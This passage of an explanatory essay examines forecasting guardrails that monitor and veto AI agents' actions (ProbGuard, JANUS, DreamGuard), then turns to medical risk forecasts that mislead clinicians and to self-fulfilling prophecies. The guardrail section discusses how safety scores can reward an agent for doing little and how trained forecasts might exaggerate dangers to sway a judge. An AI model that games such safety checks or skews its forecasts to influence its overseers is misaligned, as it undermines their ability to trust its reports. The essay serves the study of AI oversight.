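| Irrelevant text in place of the forecasts | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The guardrail with inverted forecasts had the best safety score, presumably because an agent that gets little done also breaks few rules. A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail predicts well, unless the agent also keeps finishing its work. With the normal forecasts, Qwen did keep finishing its work, but another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, lost 8 points of task completion.

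Better information about each action didn't solve the problem. When the researchers tested every proposed action in a separate copy of the environment first, Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. An action can be harmless in itself and still lead to trouble several steps later.

*JANUS* provides better evidence that forecasts can help. Xiong and colleagues trained a single model to write a short forecast of where an agent's work is heading and then judge whether the work is safe. On a test of long plans, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 84% without a guardrail, 16.3% when the model judged without a forecast, and 7.5% when it used its forecast. The forecast more than halved the unsafe outcomes. Replacing it with a summary of what actually happened next lowered the rate only a little further, to 5.3%. The two studies used different tests, but one likely reason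 their results differ is that this model was trained to use its own forecasts.

In training, half of each forecast's reward came from matching the rest of the recorded run, and half came from helping the model reach the right verdict. Forecasts could therefore be rewarded for their effect on a reader, which sounds like training that the Scientist AI design forbids. But no forecast could earn more by changing what happened, because the runs were simulations that had already finished and the correct verdicts were fixed. A forecast might still earn more by exaggerating a danger if the model's judgements were otherwise too lenient, so the forecasts aren't necessarily honest in the Scientist AI sense.

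The computation required is another obstacle, since many of these guardrails use a large model to reason about every action. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a small network that keeps a running estimate of risk. ProbGuard can calculate its probabilities in advance and look them up in less than a twentieth of a second.

### Who makes the decision

A guardrail's ratings become vetoes once a simple rule uses them to block actions, so describing the guardrail as only a predictor leaves out its part in the decision. A commenter on the Scientist AI proposal argued against this kind of description with the example of the chess-rating model, which becomes a player once people use its ratings to choose moves.

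The earlier defence still holds for the Predictor alone, because an honest Predictor gives the same answer however people use that answer. Suppose a programmer reverses the rule by mistake, so that the guardrail releases every action rated above 0.01 and blocks the rest. The Predictor still reports 0.3 for the driver update, even though the guardrail now releases the update and it breaks the lighting software. A Predictor that was trying to protect the software would report 0.01 or lower to get the update blocked.

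Together, however, the Predictor and the rule form a guardrail that is an agent with respect to this harm, by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The guardrail blocks the update because of what the update would bring about. If the driver's makers fixed the fault, the estimate would fall and the guardrail would release the update. Bengio and colleagues accept this, calling the guarded system "intentionally consequence-sensitive".

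A veto gives less control than choosing a chess move, because the guardrail can only pick from what the agent proposes. But if the agent has to keep revising its proposals until one passes, the guardrail's standards shape what the agent ends up doing.

Agency seems to belong to the whole system, but this leaves open who is responsible for the verdicts. People settled them in advance by choosing the threshold, the definition of harm and the fallback. Unlike Levi's deliberator, the guardrail doesn't treat the verdicts as its own to settle.

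Wang and Wei leave the threshold to the user, and their results show how much it matters. In tests on driving, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, while one of 0.7 raised an alarm on every safe drive. The household robot, which ran on a small and now old model, gave these results:

| Monitor's response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
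| Stop if it is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the robot if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

No forecast can show which of these rows is best. That depends on how bad an unsafe run is compared with an unfinished task.

Defining harm is harder than choosing a number. ProbGuard relies on experts to list the unsafe situations. *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate computers, traces its failures partly to the quality of the safety policy that people give it. Bengio and colleagues want humans to define the harmful event, and admit that finding a definition that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem. They say their own definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system, but it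 also somewhat influences training, since they require the Predictor to train on questions about the chosen harm. In *JANUS*, by contrast, the people who built the guardrail chose the categories (safe, unsafe and potentially unsafe), but another AI model, GPT-5.5, assigned all 75,180 training examples to them.

The fallback can matter as much as the threshold. The last two rows of the robot's results use the same forecasting model and threshold (0.9) but different fallbacks. When the guardrail warned the robot instead of stopping it, the robot finished more than four times as many tasks but had more than five times as many unsafe runs.

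## Risk scores and forecasts shown to the people who decide

A guardrail's rule acts on a forecast automatically, but hospitals, courts and schools more often show the forecast to a person who makes the decision. Suppose a clinician sees a model's forecast that a cancer patient will survive for two months, and has to choose between heavy treatment and palliative care. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that the same forecast can support opposite decisions. If the patients in the model's training data had received hardly any treatment, heavy treatment might give this patient longer. If they had received the heaviest treatment available, heavy treatment would probably only add to this patient's suffering.

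### What the number assumes

A survival forecast can assume that doctors will treat the patient as they treated similar patients in the past, that the patient will get no treatment, or that the patient will get the treatment the clinician is considering. The clinician needs the third kind of forecast for each of her options. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model that ignores treatment gives the first kind, because its data mix treated and untreated patients in whatever proportion past doctors chose.

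If doctors treated 90% of past patients like this one, chosen more or less at random, two very different drugs could lead to the same forecast.

| | Helpful drug | Harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving six months with treatment | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Chance without treatment | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Forecast that ignores treatment | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.47 | 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.47 |

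The clinician sees 0.47 in both cases, although she should treat in one and not in the other. The 0.9 in the calculation is in effect a probability for the choice she is now making. Spohn argued that a deliberator has no use for such a number, and using it here hides the two numbers she does need, the risk if she treats and the risk if she doesn't.

Mistakes of this kind have come close to harming patients. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of deaths from pneumonia that was meant to identify low-risk patients whom hospitals could safely treat at home. The model gave people with asthma a low risk because past patients with asthma had received intensive care, which new patients would have lost by going home. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. Its developers ignored that some patients started taking statins during the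 ten years the forecast covers, so a patient's risk may look low because similar patients later took the drug.

Adding treatment to the model as another input isn't enough to predict the effect of changing the treatment. A New Zealand model based on over 400,000 people gives one woman who takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry lowers the figure to 8%, but that doesn't mean she should stop taking the drug. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, so taking it is a sign of higher risk. The 8% describes people who happened not to take the drug, and doesn't predict what would happen if she intervened by stopping it.

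### Learning from a forecast

Nyberg and colleagues model a clinician who reasons perfectly but can't see the training data. She uses the forecast as a clue to those data, updating her beliefs about past patients, their doses and how well the drug works. She then estimates what the drug would do for her own patient and chooses a dose.

In their simulation, a patient's survival in months is, apart from random variation,

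12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

Each unit of the drug adds one month. Past doctors gave a patient of weight 80 an average dose of 12, so an accurate model forecasts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. The clinician can give a dose of 10 or 20. The extra ten units would actually add ten months, and she chooses 20 if she thinks they will add more than five.

To simplify, suppose she knows everything except the drug's effect and feels certain about the past doses. The patient would live for 4 months without the drug, so she attributes the other 12 months to the drug.

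| Her belief about the average past dose | Effect she infers per unit | Expected gain from the extra ten units | Dose she gives | Patient's true expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 1.0 months | 10 months | 20 | 24 months |
| 30 | 0.4 months | 4 months | 10 | 14 months |

In the second row, the clinician reasoned soundly from an accurate forecast, but the patient lost ten months because the clinician was wrong about how past doctors had behaved. Without the forecast, the clinician might have kept a correct belief about the drug and given the higher dose.

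In the full simulation, where the clinician is uncertain about several things, Nyberg and colleagues made one of her beliefs wrong at a time. They ran each setting 50 times with a model trained on 1,000 simulated patients, and compared the results with those of a clinician who saw no forecast. When she was wrong only about the drug's effect, the forecast corrected that belief and her patients did better. When she was wrong about past doses, the forecast could give her a false belief about the drug and make her patients worse off. Wrong beliefs about the other influences on survival changed her decisions only if they were extreme. The results hardly changed when the simulated patients had up to 32 relevant characteristics instead of one.

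A more accurate model would not solve this problem. Nyberg and colleagues give an example in which a helpful drug given above a reference dose and a harmful drug given below it produce the same survival records. A clinician can't tell the two drugs apart from a perfectly calibrated forecast, but can if told what doses past patients received. They therefore recommend full documentation and training for users. They also suggest asking clinicians about their beliefs before a hospital adopts a model and simulating what each would do with its forecasts.

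The simulation covers one forecast in an artificial population, and real clinicians don't update their beliefs so exactly. It is good evidence that better reasoning alone won't make these forecasts safe, but it can't show how often they mislead people in practice.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can also do harm by leading a hospital to withhold treatment from patients who would benefit from it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The hospital wants to treat fewer people, so it decides to reserve radiotherapy for patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

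Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing kind.

| | Forecast | Six-month survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 0.6 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 0.4 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (untreated) |

Twenty more patients die under the new rule, yet the model scores better on the measure that hospitals check most often. That measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' results now differ more.

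The same measure can fall when a model saves lives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns clinicians of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, so that they can give fluids and drugs in time. If 60 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would develop low blood pressure without early treatment, and treatment reduces the 60 to 30, the measure drops from 0.71 to 0.57. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then stop using it.

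van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that neither case is a fluke. In their simple setting, where a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now treats according to the forecast, a rise in this measure can mean harm or benefit. To tell which, one has to know what the hospital did before and whether it now treats the patients with good or bad forecasts.

A calibration check would give a warning in the radiotherapy case, since only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose forecasts stay calibrated after a hospital starts using them has either changed no treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. But the warning doesn't show whether the change was good or bad, and the usual response is to retrain the model. The retrained model would forecast 0.2 for fast-growing tumours. That forecast is self-consistent,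 like the founder's 0.1, so it would pass every later check even though patients were still dying for lack of treatment.

Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example from intensive care. A model forecasts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients die without it, and the model, retrained on their outcomes, forecasts a 0% chance. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it because none of them will have received it.

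Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If a hospital withdraws treatment because of a forecast and the patient dies, the records look the same whether or not treatment would have saved the patient, so doctors can't learn from the death whether the forecast was right.

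*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help, but doctors may have treated those patients because they seemed stronger than their records suggested. Their survival would then exaggerate how much treatment could help other patients with poor forecasts.

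### Evaluating decision support as an intervention

If accuracy can rise when patients do worse and fall when they do better, an accuracy test can't show whether a hospital should use a model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing such a model is a policy change, and that institutions should evaluate it as one. Institutions should ask whether people do better than they would have without the model, for example if the institution had given out scarce help by lottery.

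Their examples show why the whole arrangement needs testing. In a six-year randomised trial, an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate at Georgia State University by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found little or no benefit. In another trial, researchers gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended an employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, which a test of the tool's accuracy would not have revealed.

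Van Geloven and colleagues recommend testing hospital models with a cluster-randomised trial, in which some hospitals use the model, others don't, and researchers compare patient outcomes. Such a trial would have detected the twenty deaths in the radiotherapy example. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that these trials are the best test, but point out that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Those drawbacks are a reason to save trials for models that influence serious decisions, but they don't make measuring accuracy an adequate substitute.

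### Knowing that an AI has predicted one's choice

The forecasts so far concern what will happen to a patient, but a forecast can also concern the decision-maker's own choice, and it may influence her even if she never learns what it is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this by giving 1,305 people a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted she would take both. The researchers told participants that their choice couldn't change what was already in the box.

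As in the usual version, taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only box B. In a comparison group, a random device filled box B. No AI predicted anything in either group. In the first study, for instance, the program always recorded a prediction of one box, so everyone who took only box B got $1 less than they would have by taking both.

| Study | Participants | Situation | Share who took only box B, or made the equivalent choice |
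|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI | 41.0% |
| | | Random device | 26.0% |
| 2 | 601 | AI | 45.0% |
| | | AI, after a chat with it | 42.0% |
| | | Random device, with or without trial draws | 15.3% |
| 3 | 303 | AI, in everyday stories | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert, in the same stories | 36.6% |
| | | No predictor | 10.6% |

In the second study, participants chatted with a language model instructed to make them feel "Understood" and "Predicted", but the chat made no significant difference. In one story in the third study, a company has already decided whether to hire the participant, based on a prediction of whether she will accept interviews elsewhere. Some participants turned down another interview, although this couldn't affect the decision. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI, so the effect isn't unique to AI.

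Naito and Shirado explain the results by a shift from causal to evidential reasoning. But evidential reasoning favours taking one box only if the AI is fairly accurate. If the AI is right with probability a, the calculation gives

Only box B: 3a

Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − a)

so taking only box B is better if a is above 2/3. In the second study, people in the AI groups thought on average that it would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14. Those who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both, so many of them seem to have chosen wrongly even by evidential standards.

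Some participants' comments suggest confusion. Several said they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of both boxes, so they took only one. If they were right about the AI, that box was empty. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that mentioning an AI's prediction changes what people choose, but weaker evidence about how they reason.

The fourth study had 201 participants, who played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For 100 participants, the AI always predicted one box, and about half of this group took one box throughout. For the other 101, it always predicted both boxes, and the share taking one box fell to 30.6% by the last round. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed.

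Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the predictions did help to make themselves true. But a simple explanation is that people in the second group found box B empty every time, so they had good reason to take the dollar in box A as well. More surprisingly, 30.6% still took only box B after four empty boxes. This is twice the rate with the random device in the second study, although the fourth study had no random group of its own.

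### What an adviser should report

None of these forecasts came from a system that was seeking an outcome. The radiotherapy model was fitted to old records, and its forecasts would have been the same whatever the hospital did with them. The box experiments had no forecaster, though people believed there was one. So even if a developer proves that a predictor isn't outcome-seeking, showing its forecasts to people may still change what they do, for better or worse. The people who wrote the hospital's treatment rule made the harmful choice, but they relied on a number that didn't measure what they needed to know.

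A person who learns of a forecast of her own choice has to decide whether it is evidence of anything that matters. Suppose the clinician reads that she will probably treat her patient, because doctors treated 90% of similar patients. This may be useful evidence about the drug if those doctors had information that the model lacks. It is much weaker evidence if they were all following the same forecast. Either way, as Joyce argued, being likely to treat is not in itself a reason to treat. Likewise, participants in the box game had reason to care about the prediction only if it was evidence about box B, and nobody had given them any record of the AI's accuracy.

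van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide treatment should give a forecast for each option, which they call "predictions under interventions". For the helpful drug, the clinician would see 0.50 with treatment and 0.20 without. She could compare them directly, and she wouldn't have to guess what past doctors did.

Forecasting the outcome of each treatment option is harder than forecasting what usually happens. Randomised trials provide the best data, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary patient records must measure and correct for whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these corrections rest on strong assumptions, which may be wrong or may not hold in another hospital. Forecasts for each option can therefore be less certain, but they at least answer the clinician's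 question.

The risk for each option also depends on later choices. "No statins today" could mean never taking them or starting in three years, and the ten-year risks differ. To give one number, the model has to predict what the doctor and patient will choose later. As with White's caller, predicting those choices is legitimate because neither the doctor nor the patient can settle them today.

Stating the expected choice can also be useful. A ward manager planning how many beds to keep free makes no decision about the drug, and needs the overall forecast of 0.47 and the 90% chance of treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues accept forecasts based on current care for this kind of planning and for giving patients psychological support. The clinician may also benefit, since the misled clinician in the simulation lacked a record of how often past doctors gave the drug and at what dose.

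The box experiments suggest some caution in wording this figure. "Doctors treated 90% of similar patients" gives the clinician the same information as "you will probably treat this patient", without implying that her choice is already known. The figure will also go out of date sooner than the forecasts for the two options. If clinicians see forecasts of 0.50 with treatment and 0.20 without, and start treating everyone, the expected choice rises from 90% to 100% and the overall forecast from 0.47 to 0.50, but the forecasts for the two options remain correct.
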